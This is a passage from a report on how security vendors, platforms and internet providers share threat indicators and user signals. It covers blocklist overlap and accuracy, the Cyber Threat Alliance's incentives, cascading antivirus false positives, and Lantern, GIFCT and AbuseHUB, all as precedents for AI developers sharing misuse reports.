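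The complete lists had more in common than the matches suggest. HaGeZi's and Toulouse's lists shared 55,451 domains, but users looked up only 27 names that matched both. HaGeZi's list had 691,626 entries that September. If it was about as long in June, the names that matched it amounted to roughly 0.4% of its entries, while the names that matched both lists amounted to only 0.05% of the shared entries. One possible explanation is that many shared entries are old domains that have spread from list to list and that few people still visit. If so, agreement between lists may partly reflect how old an entry is.

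The 0.18% figure should not be compared with the 1.4% of queries that the British government's service blocked in 2022, because the British figure is a share of all queries, while Plonka and colleagues counted each name once, however often users looked it up. A single popular domain could greatly change the share of blocked queries but would barely affect the number of names.

The study probably also underestimates what the lists would catch in normal use. Its copies of the lists were from June 13 or 15, so they were 4 to 12 days old when users made the lookups. A resolver would normally load updates much more often. The age of the lists matters most for phishing domains, which criminals often abandon within days, and may partly explain why the OTX list matched so little. The results also come from one week on one network, whose users may visit different sites from the general public.

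### Why the lists share so little

One explanation for the low overlap between feeds is that each producer sees a different part of the threat. A company that runs mail filters finds phishing links, and one that sets up decoy servers finds password guessers. If there are millions of malicious addresses and each producer finds a few thousand, their lists will rarely overlap even if every entry is correct.

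The other explanation is that curators define "threat" differently, so their lists would differ even if they had seen the same evidence. One curator may list a domain because it once hosted malware, while another may list it only if it still does. One may list an aggressive tracker as spyware, while another may leave it out as advertising.

Plonka and colleagues found that one curator persistently blocked a frequently queried domain, which the paper does not name, while another made sure it stayed open. Both curators evidently knew about the domain, so a lack of data cannot explain the disagreement. An operator that combined the two lists would have to decide who was right, probably without knowing either curator's reasons.

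Combining feeds improves protection if their producers see different parts of the threat. But if the producers define threats differently, a combined list blocks everything that any one of them objects to, and false positives accumulate.

In the older results, the telescope confirmed 85% of the entries on the scanner feeds, although most of those entries appeared on only one feed. The low overlap among scanner feeds is therefore mostly due to producers seeing different parts of a huge population. But the telescope confirmed only 8% of the entries on one small feed labelled "scan". Its producer may have detected scanners that avoided the telescope, made many mistakes or used the word differently. Li and colleagues noted that "scanner" can mean a computer that looks for open ports or one that tests for particular flaws, and that some feeds label entries only "malicious" or "suspicious".

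The two paid vendors also seem to have seen different activity, since their feeds overlapped very little even for attackers that both tracked. This evidence is weaker because vendors may disagree about which attacks belong to a group.

Nobody has run such a test on the three free lists. For each of the 3,110 names that appeared on only one list, researchers could ask the other curators whether they had rejected it or never seen it. They could also give several curators the same evidence about the same domains and have them judge it first by their own definitions, then by a common one. If most disagreements disappeared under the common definition, the lists differ because their definitions do. If the curators already agreed under their own definitions, the lists differ because each curator sees different evidence.

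Both tests would be easier if lists recorded where each entry came from. Plonka and colleagues call for such records and for a common taxonomy of what lists are meant to block, so that operators can compare lists with the same purpose. They point out that *SAC127*, the ICANN committee's report on DNS blocking, recommends that operators have a clear policy but does not discuss the evidence behind the lists. They also expect AI-driven blocking to make it harder to tell what is blocked and why.

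A common taxonomy would matter at least as much to AI developers, because each company writes its own rules about acceptable use. If one company reported an account for "cyber misuse", another would need to know whether the user had attacked a hospital or asked for help with a security course.

### Why accuracy is hard to measure

To measure accuracy, researchers need ground truth, an independent and reliable record of which items are malicious. Li and colleagues knew of no way to establish it at any reasonable scale. The telescope works for scanners because they contact addresses at random, but it would not detect a phishing site or an attack on one particular company.

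Researchers often check feeds against VirusTotal, a service that runs files and web addresses through dozens of security scanners. Li and colleagues used it to check a sample of 80,000 hashes from Facebook's ThreatExchange feed. At least one scanner flagged 12% of them as malicious. VirusTotal had records of another 50%, but no scanner flagged them, and it had no record of 37%.

Those figures could mean that most of the feed was wrong, or that Facebook faced threats that ordinary antivirus companies did not see, such as malicious browser extensions aimed at its users. Li and colleagues thought the second explanation quite possible, and less than 1% of the feed's hashes matched known legitimate software. But the test cannot show which explanation is right, because it gives the same result for a new, correct entry as for a wrong one.

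The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer project, encountered this problem when it published a free blocklist to catch scams that existing defences missed. To avoid false positives, it automatically accepted a domain only if at least 10 VirusTotal scanners had flagged it, by which point the domain was hardly a new discovery. It manually reviewed domains with 4 to 9 flags and dropped those with fewer, though it later relaxed the rule for some trusted companies. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that only about 5% of the domains that members submitted through the coalition's main sharing group reached the blocklist.

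The apparent size of a threat can depend heavily on how many scanners must flag a domain before it counts as malicious. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues collected about 3 million domains with pandemic-related words in their names. At least one scanner flagged 188,305 of them, about 300 times as many as the 610 flagged by 10 or more. In most cases, only Fortinet's scanner had flagged the domain, and it may have either caught threats the others missed or wrongly flagged harmless domains.

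A clearing house that collects and checks AI developers' reports before passing them on would face the same choice. If it waited for several companies to report the same account, it would make fewer mistakes but might pass on very little. If it accepted a single report, it would need another way to check the evidence.

People can also inspect entries by hand, but the sites are often offline by the time they look. The researchers visited 250 domains within four hours of their appearance on the coalition's blocklist, and 71% were already unavailable. They found 26 abusive sites and 3 legitimate ones. Their false-positive rate of 1% is the 3 legitimate sites as a share of all 250 domains. Among the 29 sites they could clearly classify, the rate was about 10%. Neither figure is very reliable, because malicious sites probably disappear faster than legitimate ones and the researchers decided unclear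 cases in the list's favor.

Later work still has this problem. *FeedMeter*, a platform that monitored more than 150 free sources over four years, uses eight measures that only approximate quality.

### Warnings about attacks on critical infrastructure

A more recent study gives a more favourable picture of public sources, but it measures something different. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 confirmed attacks on power companies, hospitals and other essential services between 2010 and 2024 with 12 control cases, in which a serious weakness became public but nobody reported an attack with operational effects within 180 days. It measured how often each source published something relevant to a real attack, and how often it did so when no attack was known to follow.

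Published research from major security companies covered 42 of the 54 attacks, or 78%. Adding alerts from US-CERT, the US government's cyber-emergency team, raised coverage to 92.6%. This is far above the coverage of less than 2% that Li and colleagues found for scanners. The two results are compatible because Emeksiz and colleagues counted an attack as covered if a source had published anything with a verified link to it, such as a report on the group responsible. Such a source could still miss nearly all the addresses that the attackers used.

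The way the researchers chose attacks also raised the figure. They included an attack only if at least one public signal had appeared by the day it happened, so the total omits attacks that came without warning. They also counted signals published after the attack, although leaving these out lowered the coverage of company research only from 78% to 74%.

The comparison with control cases adds information that the older studies lacked. The US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, had entries for 11 of the 12 control cases but only 11 of the 54 attacks. It would be a very poor source of attack warnings, but it is meant to list flaws whether or not anyone exploits them. Much of a source's apparent inaccuracy may come from using it for the wrong purpose, which is a good reason for the common taxonomy that Plonka and colleagues want.

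Six groups of sources, including the US-CERT alerts, had published nothing about any of the 12 control cases. With so few controls, a source that reported on as many as one harmless case in five could produce the same result by luck.

Emeksiz and colleagues did not buy any paid feeds. They cite the 2.5% to 4.0% overlap between the two paid vendors as a sign that such feeds would add little coverage. This seems backwards. Low overlap means that most of what each vendor lists is missing from the other's feed, so a second feed could add a lot if its entries are correct and useful.

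The precision figures also need care, because they depend on the share of cases that were attacks. Company research covered 42 attacks and 4 control cases, which gave it a precision of 91%. But attacks made up 82% of the cases in the study, and in practice most weaknesses that become public do not lead to a known attack on essential services. If only 10% of cases led to one, and company research still covered 78% of attacks and 33% of the other cases, its precision would be 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.30), or about 21%. About four in five of its warnings would then be false alarms.

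## How competing security companies pool indicators

Because feeds overlap so little, security companies could learn a lot from each other's indicators, but sharing would also help rivals that sell to the same customers. Some companies share anyway, and the best-documented example is the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA), a non-profit with 39 members.

### The Cyber Threat Alliance

In 2014, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec made a handshake agreement to share threat data. Whitbey (2026), who helped set up the Cyber Threat Alliance for Palo Alto Networks, recalls in *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA* that the idea seemed radical because vendors treated such data as a competitive advantage. After a 90-day trial, the members needed a more precise way to measure each company's contribution, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017).

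CTA became a non-profit in 2017. Its founders also include Check Point and Cisco. Its website, Cyber Threat Alliance, lists it as a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations. Governments cannot join. In a podcast interview, Palo Alto Networks' *Frenemies With Benefits* (2025), CTA's president, Michael Daniel, explained that the alliance did not want to appear to be doing a government's bidding.

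*Cyber Threat Alliance Welcomes Seceon as Newest Member* (Jarvis, 2026) lists the alliance's six founders and 33 other members as of November 2026. None of them is a frontier AI developer. Several frontier AI developers belong to a separate body, the Frontier Model Forum.

CTA's chief analytic officer, Jenkins, describes the exchange in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it*. Members send indicators to a shared platform in the STIX format, and CTA encourages them to add context, such as the attacker's techniques. CTA tags each entry with the name of the member that sent it and discourages members from including details about victims. Other members can turn a new entry into protection for their customers within minutes.

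Jenkins put the volume at more than 3.5 million indicators a month, but his article is undated and the figure is probably several years old. Members' shares of the total probably differ a lot. Brown (2026) writes in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* that Trinity Cyber contributes several thousand indicators a week, which would be about 1% of Jenkins's figure at most.

Security companies sometimes benefit from learning that their competitors haven't seen something either. When the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in 2017, companies assumed that it arrived by email, and each thought it had missed the messages. On a call held by CTA, none of its 14 members at the time could report such an email. They started looking elsewhere, and WannaCry turned out to spread through a flaw in Windows networking. Daniel told SC Media that the call probably cut the response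 time by 24 to 72 hours. This is his own estimate, and most accounts of CTA's benefits come from the alliance or its members.

### When it pays to withhold

Suppose companies A and B each collect indicators that the other lacks. Every week, each company's indicators are worth $5,000 to the other, and sharing them costs the sender $2,000 in analysts' time and sales lost as its rival's product improves. Each company decides whether to share without knowing what the other will do.

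| | B shares | B withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A shares | A gains $3,000, B gains $3,000 | A loses $2,000, B gains $5,000 |
| A withholds | A gains $5,000, B loses $2,000 | neither gains anything |

If company B shares its indicators, company A earns $3,000 by sharing its own and $5,000 by withholding them. If B withholds, A loses $2,000 by sharing and nothing by withholding. A is therefore $2,000 better off withholding whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If both withhold, each earns nothing, although each would have earned $3,000 if both had shared. Taking from a shared pool while contributing little or nothing is called free-riding.

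Now suppose that a company can see the other's indicators only if it shares its own. If B shares, A earns $3,000 by sharing and nothing by withholding, so it should share. If B withholds, A still loses $2,000 by sharing. The rule therefore makes A's choice depend on what it expects B to do. A should share if it thinks B is more than 40% likely to share, because 40% of $5,000 is $2,000. A pool with dozens of regular contributors easily meets that threshold, but a new one may not.

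The rule doesn't help if the companies are too unequal. If A is so large that B's indicators are worth only $1,000 to it, A loses money by sharing even when B shares too. A company could also meet a minimum with useless entries. If these cost A only $500 to send, it would earn $4,500 a week, more than it would earn by sharing honestly.

CTA therefore checks both quantity and quality. Its bylaws require members to submit a minimum amount of data each week, and CTA grades what they submit. The minimum also applies to affiliate members such as SOCRadar. According to Jenkins, members must contribute to get full access to the pool, and the scoring algorithm rewards prompt submissions and useful context.

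When CTA had 26 members, Daniel told SC Media that it could expel a freeloader but had never had to. CTA had also never rejected an applicant for failing to meet its criteria. The lack of expulsions may mean that the rule works, but a very low minimum could also explain it.

AMTSO, an industry body that sets standards for testing antivirus products, asks members for at least 200 malicious samples a day in return for full access to its malware pool (AMTSO, 2025). The pool receives about 75,000 new samples a month, which 12 or 13 companies could supply at 200 a day. Unless many submissions are duplicates, few members can be reaching the threshold.

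### What vendors still compete on

Daniel argues that almost no security company makes its money selling indicators. Customers pay for products that use the indicators well, for good service and for knowledge of their industry. A vendor with more data can improve all of these, so he thinks pooling indicators moves competition "up the value chain" without reducing it.

A company that depends on expensive subscriptions to its threat data has much more to lose from a pool than one that sells firewalls. In *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*, Daniel (2025) accepts that appeals to the greater good are not enough and that companies need business reasons to share. Even willing companies may neglect sharing because it is rarely anybody's main job. Daniel told Palo Alto Networks that sharing usually works when an executive has made it a priority.

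AI developers don't sell lists of suspicious users, so they should have less revenue to lose by sharing them.

Vendors also compete for publicity when they discover an attack. CTA's early-sharing programme lets them keep the credit while giving rivals time to prepare. A member shows the others a report before publishing it, and they keep it secret until it is published. Between May 2018 and the time Jenkins wrote, members shared more than 215 reports this way, usually 24 to 72 hours before publication. The Cyber Threat Alliance (2025) still gave that range in October 2025.

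Michael Sikorski of Palo Alto Networks, who sits on CTA's board, said in the same podcast that he often gets many questions when a rival publishes research. One of the first is whether his company already has protections for its customers, and early sharing lets him have an answer ready. It also gives him a head start on attackers, who typically begin to copy a published attack within 48 to 72 hours. Daniel said members respect the embargoes.

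CTA staff read out an antitrust statement at the start of every meeting, and members may not discuss prices, products or future plans. Members have also agreed on how to discuss security flaws in each other's products. A researcher who has seen attackers exploit a rival's firewall can publish the finding without the rival's approval, but should warn the rival first and avoid sensationalism. AI developers could use a similar agreement, since a warning about misuse may reveal how someone got past the sender's safeguards.

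### Kaspersky's harmless files

Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) see each other's indicators. On VirusTotal, which checks files with many vendors' scanners, vendors can also see each other's verdicts. VirusTotal sends vendors samples that their own scanners may have missed, and a vendor under pressure can copy its rivals' label.

Product tests gave vendors a reason to flag the same files as their rivals. Kalkuhl (2010), then an analyst at the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, explained that some tests used hundreds of thousands of files, too many for the testers to examine, so the testers classified many of them partly by how many scanners flagged them. A vendor that correctly ignored a harmless file could lose marks because its rivals had wrongly flagged it.

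As a test in 2009, a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to label it as malicious and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file.

Kaspersky then ran a larger version for journalists visiting Moscow. According to its blog, Securelist, it created 20 harmless files, added fake detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. Within about ten days, as many as 14 other vendors had also flagged the ten falsely labeled files.

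The figure "as many as 14" is easy to misread because several of these vendors had flagged only one or two of the ten files, as the vendor ESET pointed out on its blog, WeLiveSecurity (2010). At least one had called them "suspicious", not malicious, and only in its online scanner. ESET also suggested that some vendors' software might have flagged the files by mistake without copying anyone. ESET had an interest in the matter as a competitor, but it was not among the 14.

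The fake labels may also have done lasting harm. Citing a press report, ESET said that at least two products later flagged a new "hello world" program, a harmless beginner's exercise, built with the same compiler and settings as Kaspersky's files. ESET wondered whether a vendor had turned the fake detections into a general rule against anything built that way.

Kaspersky said it didn't want to discredit anyone and that other scanners' verdicts had influenced its own detections too. Two months later, it publicly made a similar mistake. Panda Security had created a test file that at first only Panda's and Symantec's scanners flagged. On March 20, 2010, ten days after Panda's detection, Kaspersky labelled the file as Bredolab, a specific backdoor unrelated to the file. The timing suggests copying but doesn't prove it.

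Another Russian vendor, Dr.Web, found that a false label could spread even if nobody planted it. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and said that they were clean. Seven products flagged them, and a week later half of the antivirus products did, although Dr.Web had never labelled them malicious.

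### The sabotage allegation

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky employees said the company had secretly tried for years to make rival products treat harmless files as malicious (Menn, 2015, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*). They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets, and said that some of these companies' products had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers.

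Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* quotes the report on one alleged technique, in which Kaspersky's engineers added malicious code to a common and important program and sent the file anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals would correctly flag the doctored file, but if it was similar enough to the original, their detection rules might match the clean version too.

In the 2010 test, Kaspersky put a false label on a harmless file under its own name. The alleged attacks would not have required it to lie about the doctored file, which did contain bad code. The rivals would have made the mistake themselves by writing a rule that was too broad.

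Kaspersky called the accusations "meritless and simply false" in a statement reported in TechCentral.ie's *Kaspersky denies faking anti-virus info to thwart rivals* (2015), and said they came from disgruntled former employees. It also told Reuters that an unknown party had attacked it in the same way in November 2012, tricking it into flagging files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

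ESET and Dr.Web confirmed that a false positive could spread from vendor to vendor, but neither confirmed the sabotage. Dr.Web's Sharov doubted that Kaspersky would have deliberately attacked its competitors, and he questioned the timing of the report, which appeared as US-Russian relations were worsening. He was not neutral, since Dr.Web was also a Russian company, but it was Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia.

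The allegation against Kaspersky rests on anonymous sources, and it is hard to assess how much damage such attacks did. Reuters noted that antivirus products produce false positives for many reasons and that vendors often catch them after only a few customers have noticed. Still, someone probably poisoned vendors' data, because Kaspersky and its accusers both described attacks in which an outsider tricked a vendor into flagging legitimate software, though they disagreed about who was responsible.

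### When agreement is not confirmation

When vendors copy each other's verdicts, their agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose 10% of the files on a service are malicious, and each scanner flags 90% of the malicious files and 1% of the harmless ones. If one scanner flags a file, the file is about 91% likely to be malicious. If three scanners flag it and their errors are independent, the chance that it is harmless falls to about 1 in 81,000. But if two of the three copied the other's verdict, the file is still about 91% likely to be malicious, because only one vendor has examined it.

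Counting verdicts is therefore a risky way to decide what to block. At least one of Kaspersky's harmless files would have met the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition's threshold of ten VirusTotal flags.

A clearing house for AI misuse could mistake repeated reports for independent evidence if it waited for several developers to report an account. Suppose one developer bans a user and warns the others, and two of them ban the same user because of the warning. If all three report their bans, the clearing house has three reports based on one company's evidence.

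Even without any copying, a member could poison a pool by deliberately submitting harmless items as malicious to embarrass a rival or hurt a third party. Outsiders can do the same if the pool accepts anonymous submissions. When the items are files, the victim is usually a software company or its customers, but a false account-level signal could lead several AI developers to ban one person.

### How pools protect themselves

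CTA's tags discourage poisoning because members have to stand by what they submit. The tags only partly help with copied verdicts, because the sender may not be the original source. Five members could find the same domain on one free feed and each submit it under their own name. A recipient would need to know how each member found the domain to tell whether these were separate sightings.

The most direct defence is for each recipient to check the evidence itself. Sharov said that a company that analyses every file would never be fooled by tests like his, and ESET called validation the cure. In *Cascading false positives*, a joint statement on Securelist, ESET and Kaspersky analysts added that VirusTotal's operator had never endorsed using the service as a substitute for checking samples. ESET's absence from the list of 14 is consistent with this advice, but ESET is one company in one small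 test.

Checking everything also takes a lot of work. Virus laboratories were already receiving tens of thousands of samples a day in 2010, and ESET accepted that they had to automate as much as possible. Kurt Wismer, a reader commenting on KrebsOnSecurity's article, objected that vendors who recheck each other's work duplicate labour that collaboration is meant to divide. Vendors could reduce this duplication by rechecking only a random sample and any entry that would affect many customers.

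To check an indicator, a recipient also needs the evidence behind it. Two antivirus companies can examine the same file and reach independent conclusions. An AI developer that receives only an email address and the label "cyber misuse" cannot check the label, because the conversations behind it are on another company's servers.

Vendors can guard against the attack that Reuters described by testing each new detection rule on a large collection of known clean files before they release it. If a rule written for a doctored file also flags the original program, they can narrow it. Rechecking the doctored file wouldn't prevent the attack, because that file really is malicious. Sharov considered testing on clean files essential but said that Dr.Web still had false positives, because nobody can collect every clean file.

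Pools can also judge contributors by their record. Quad9 keeps a reputation score for each supplier, and AMTSO contacts members that send low-value samples. AMTSO reports that about 90% of submissions to its pool are verifiably malicious, but it doesn't say what the share was before it began contacting members, so whether this helped is unclear.

Reputation scores are a weak defence against false data from a trusted contributor. Other vendors probably copied Kaspersky in 2010 because its detections were usually right. According to Reuters's sources, Kaspersky targeted Microsoft partly because many smaller companies followed Microsoft's lead. A malicious contributor could also send accurate data for months to earn a high score before sending anything false.

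There is little evidence that these defences stop deliberate poisoning. A pool could get better evidence by repeating Kaspersky's test with its members' consent. It could plant a few harmless entries under different members' names, then count how many other members started blocking them and measure how long they took to notice the mistake.

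## How online platforms and internet providers share signals about users

Antivirus companies share information about files, and a company that doubts a rival's verdict can usually examine the file itself. Online platforms and internet providers also warn each other about people. Their arrangements are the closest precedents for what AI developers might do, because a mistake can lead to someone losing their account.

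### Lantern

The Tech Coalition, an industry association for child safety, launched Lantern in 2023 to help companies find people who sexually exploit children. Offenders often move between services. One may meet a child in a game, continue in a private chat and send money through an app, and each company sees only the activity on its own service. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 28 technology companies and 3 financial institutions had enrolled by the end of 2025. They share indicators called "signals", which may be web addresses, image hashes, keywords or account information such as usernames.

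In one case, police asked Meta about a man who was sharing abuse material and seemed to be paying for access to children. Meta investigated, reported the case to the US centre that receives such reports, and sent signals to Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find 18 accounts it linked to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. It closed the accounts, banned the users and reported them. Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. Police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to an investigation that led to several arrests.

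Under Lantern's rules, a company may share a signal only after someone there has manually reviewed it and found a link to child sexual exploitation. Sharing must also be lawful, necessary, proportionate and consistent with the company's published privacy policy. The recipient must then investigate on its own service, and may act only if it finds a violation of its own rules. Lantern cannot ban accounts automatically.

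The second investigation adds more when the recipient can see more of the evidence. In another case, the file-storage company MEGA opened a link that Meta had shared and confirmed that it led to abuse material. Block had less evidence to check. The Tech Coalition writes that without Meta's signals and explanations, the payments would have been difficult to recognise as related to child abuse. Block therefore relied partly on Meta's account of what the payments were for. The arrests suggest that Meta was right, but Block might not have noticed if Meta had been wrong.

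Sometimes a signal confirms a decision that the recipient has already made. In a Brazilian case, some of Meta's signals matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed. These matches are independent confirmation because the signals did not prompt the removals.

When the suspected offender is a child, the sender must take extra care to verify the evidence and the need to share it. The Tech Coalition also helps the sender restrict the signal to the company directly involved, so an error reaches one company instead of 31.

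Outside pressure could weaken the rule that recipients must investigate. BSR, a non-profit consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights before its launch, warned that laws might push companies to act on every signal they receive, and that some might do so automatically. Members may not accept contributions to the database directly from governments, and they must disclose any government request for access within 14 days. BSR also recommended an advisory board and a process for checking the quality of signals. It suggested that the Tech Coalition look into outside audits and access for trusted researchers once companies were using the programme regularly.

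### What Lantern's figures count

Lantern members shared 983,602 signals in 2025. Of these, 574,702 were web addresses, 369,230 were hashes and 32,729 were keywords or prompts for generative AI. Only 6,941, or 0.7%, were account information, so Lantern offers less experience with account-level signals than its size suggests. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse a decline in account information, partly because another company is more likely to find a match when it has several details about one offender.

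The next table compares the results for 2025 with those in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The table excludes any action already taken by the company that sent the signal.

| Companies acted against | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

The number of accounts fell by 69%, even though the number of companies that met Lantern's standard for active participation rose from 12 to 23. The drop does not necessarily mean Lantern became less useful. Companies report results voluntarily, and 26 did so for 2025. The Tech Coalition says year-to-year changes partly reflect how companies process signals and count results, and it describes the totals as a minimum.

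These figures are a minimum count of actions, though, and some of those actions may have been mistakes. The 2025 report does not include the number of signals that proved wrong or of users who successfully appealed, so outsiders cannot calculate Lantern's precision. Dividing accounts by signals doesn't help, because one signal can lead to many accounts, as it did at Block. Companies deleted 44,210 signals during the year, including 453 with account information, but this is not an error count either, because companies also have to delete signals when a retention period ends.

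Meta and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, take part in Lantern, but the published cases concern their social networks and gaming accounts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears in those cases, and it is unclear whether either contributes to Lantern. Members shared 5,641 signals about AI-generated or AI-altered abuse material in 2025, up from 327 a year earlier. All were web addresses from social media companies, most commonly links to services that use AI to undress people in photographs. The Tech Coalition planned to involve more AI companies in 2026 and to start a group where members with AI services could work out how to share and use signals.

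### A database of terrorist content

Anthropic joined the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017, and it had 39 members at the end of 2025. Its best-known tool is a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material.

Suppose a moderator finds a video in which an extremist group celebrates an attack. Her company computes a hash of the video, labels it and adds it to the shared database. When someone uploads the same video to another platform, that platform computes a hash of the upload, finds the match and sends the video to a reviewer, who decides what to do under that platform's own rules. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes these steps and adds that the companies do not exchange data about the people who posted the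 video.

GIFCT accepts cryptographic hashes, which find only exact copies, and perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when an image is slightly altered. PDQ, a perceptual hash for images, is 256 bits long, and a platform might treat two images as the same if at most 31 bits differ. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also more unrelated images.

Even a perfect hash match shows only that two files look alike. A recruiter, a journalist and a researcher may all post the same video with the same hash, so someone still has to look at the rest of each post.

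Members decide which hashes to submit, within criteria that GIFCT sets after consulting them and outside experts. GIFCT can also create hashes itself. Material that an attacker films during an attack gets its own label only after GIFCT's board formally activates its procedure for such events. At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items, nearly all of them images and videos. There are many more hashes than items because the database stores separate hashes for near-identical copies.

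Anthropic is not on GIFCT's list of members that use the database or are preparing to. The database would be of limited use to a chatbot developer. It could help identify a known manifesto that a user uploads, but not a new one that the model has just written.

### "Content cartels"

The legal scholar evelyn douek criticised such arrangements in her 2020 essay *The Rise of Content Cartels*, using the phrase for platforms that work together to remove material or users without adequate outside oversight. She accepted that platforms sometimes need to cooperate, but objected to the lack of accountability. When platforms share decisions, one company's error or bias can spread to all of them, and users may not know where it came from. A mistake by a platform acting alone affects one service, and people can move to another.

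The database began with a bias of this kind, because it covered only images and videos from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. GIFCT (2021) acknowledged that manifestos by the men who attacked mosques in Christchurch and a Walmart in El Paso did not qualify, although experts widely recognised them as terrorist propaganda. Even if every hash was correct, the database would still have directed all its users towards one kind of extremism. GIFCT has since added attackers' manifestos, and says the wider criteria are partly meant to address a general bias in counterterrorism towards focusing on Islamist extremism.

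Wider criteria also require more judgement. About three quarters of the labels that describe behaviour now mark content as glorifying terrorism. People can usually agree more easily that a video shows a killing than that its maker approves of the killing.

GIFCT's reply to the general criticism is that adding a hash does not automatically remove anything. Each member chooses whether to use a hash and what to do about a match. This is a good answer to the charge that GIFCT imposes decisions on its members, but members may still follow each other in practice. A small platform without Arabic-speaking reviewers has little reason to overrule a large one that employs them. Unlike GIFCT, Lantern obliges recipients to investigate.

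Meta managed the database until 2022, when GIFCT took over. GIFCT (2022) reports that each company then had to sign a new agreement, and that five companies lost access because they had never joined GIFCT. A human rights assessment by BSR made 47 recommendations in 2021, and GIFCT began publishing its progress on them. GIFCT's board consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube until members elected Discord and Twitch to join it for 2026. GIFCT announced a new advisory council in November 2026.

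Members can also use a feedback tool to say whether a hash belongs in the database, but only about 2% of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2025, the same share that GIFCT (2025) gave for the previous year. Nearly all of the feedback agreed with the original decision. However, members chose which hashes to comment on rather than checking a random sample, so this agreement may not extend to the other 98%, which have no recorded second opinion.

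GIFCT first sampled and reviewed hashes in 2022. In 2024, terrorism researchers from the US consortium START led a wider review with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says this work led to recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT planned to carry out during 2025.

A full audit of the database would be difficult because an auditor cannot tell from a hash what the original showed. Privacy law may have required the company that submitted the hash to delete the original, and then nobody can check whether the hash belongs in the database. GIFCT allows members to remove hashes for this reason. An AI clearing house would have the same problem if it kept a list of suspicious accounts longer than the developers kept the conversations.

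A member could also misuse such a database against a competitor. Open Rights Group's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism*, a wiki page, mentions a filing in which the adult website FanCentro accused its rival OnlyFans of having hashes of FanCentro performers' content placed in the database. An allegation by a rival is weak evidence. But false entries might go unnoticed for a long time, because so few hashes receive feedback.

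### How AbuseHUB warned infected subscribers

Platforms usually respond to a signal by removing content or an account. Internet providers can also warn the user, which makes sense when the user is a victim, such as the owner of a computer in a botnet, who usually doesn't know it is infected.

AbuseHUB was a clearing house through which Dutch internet providers received data about infected machines on their networks. Nine providers set it up with the registry for .nl domains and the national research network. Its members served more than 90% of the Dutch broadband market.

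The data came from organisations such as the Shadowserver Foundation, a group of volunteer security professionals. Shadowserver helped run sinkholes that recorded which IP addresses contacted them and when. AbuseHUB collected many feeds of this kind, added information about their quality and passed the entries to the providers concerned. A provider could look up which subscriber had used the address at that time and decide whether to send a warning or restrict the connection. Shadowserver and AbuseHUB did not need to know the subscriber's name.

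The Dutch government, which had helped pay for AbuseHUB, commissioned an evaluation of it. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016) used records of infected machines from 2011 to 2015. Most came from sinkholes, which produce very few false positives because hardly any healthy computers contact them. Each sinkhole covers only one botnet, so the researchers also used a spam trap, a set of addresses that exists only to receive junk mail. The spam trap detects machines from many botnets, but with more errors.

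The researchers could not count infected machines directly, so they counted IP addresses. This undercounts machines that share an address and overcounts machines whose address changes. To limit the overcounting, they counted addresses one day at a time. They then divided the counts by the number of subscribers and compared Dutch providers with providers in 59 other countries. Within the Netherlands, they compared AbuseHUB's members with non-members.

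Dutch providers consistently ranked between 50th and 60th, where 60th meant the fewest infections, and only Finnish providers consistently did better. But the Dutch ranking was about as good before AbuseHUB began operating, so it had little room to improve. Dutch providers also showed signs of cleaning up infections somewhat faster than others, but this too began before the launch. The researchers found the evidence on AbuseHUB's effect inconclusive.

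The comparison within the Netherlands looks better for AbuseHUB. Non-members' share of infections rose from about 20% in 2010 to an average of 39% in the later data. If the number of infections among non-members had stayed the same, the number among members would have fallen by about 61%. But part of this change came before AbuseHUB existed. The providers that joined may also have already cared more about infections and might have improved without AbuseHUB.

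Van Eeten and colleagues were more confident that members had better data than before. AbuseHUB gave them more feeds, kept the feeds working and gave researchers and police one place to send what they found. Some organisations still hesitated to contribute. Banks had reliable data about customers with infected computers, but worried about privacy and bad publicity. The government's cybersecurity centre also took a long time to share its data.

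Internet providers had to decide how much evidence they needed before telling a customer that a machine was infected. A false alarm would annoy the customer, but saying nothing would leave a real infection in place. Providers had earlier waited until two independent feeds listed the same customer. Van Eeten and colleagues considered this too cautious, because an infected machine typically had less than a 1% chance of appearing on two feeds at once. Under this rule, more than 90% of the entries would never lead to a clean-up.

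The amount of evidence needed to act on a report depends on the action. One reasonably reliable report may be enough to justify an email advising someone to scan their computer, but it is much weaker grounds for closing an account that somebody depends on.

### A father loses his Google account

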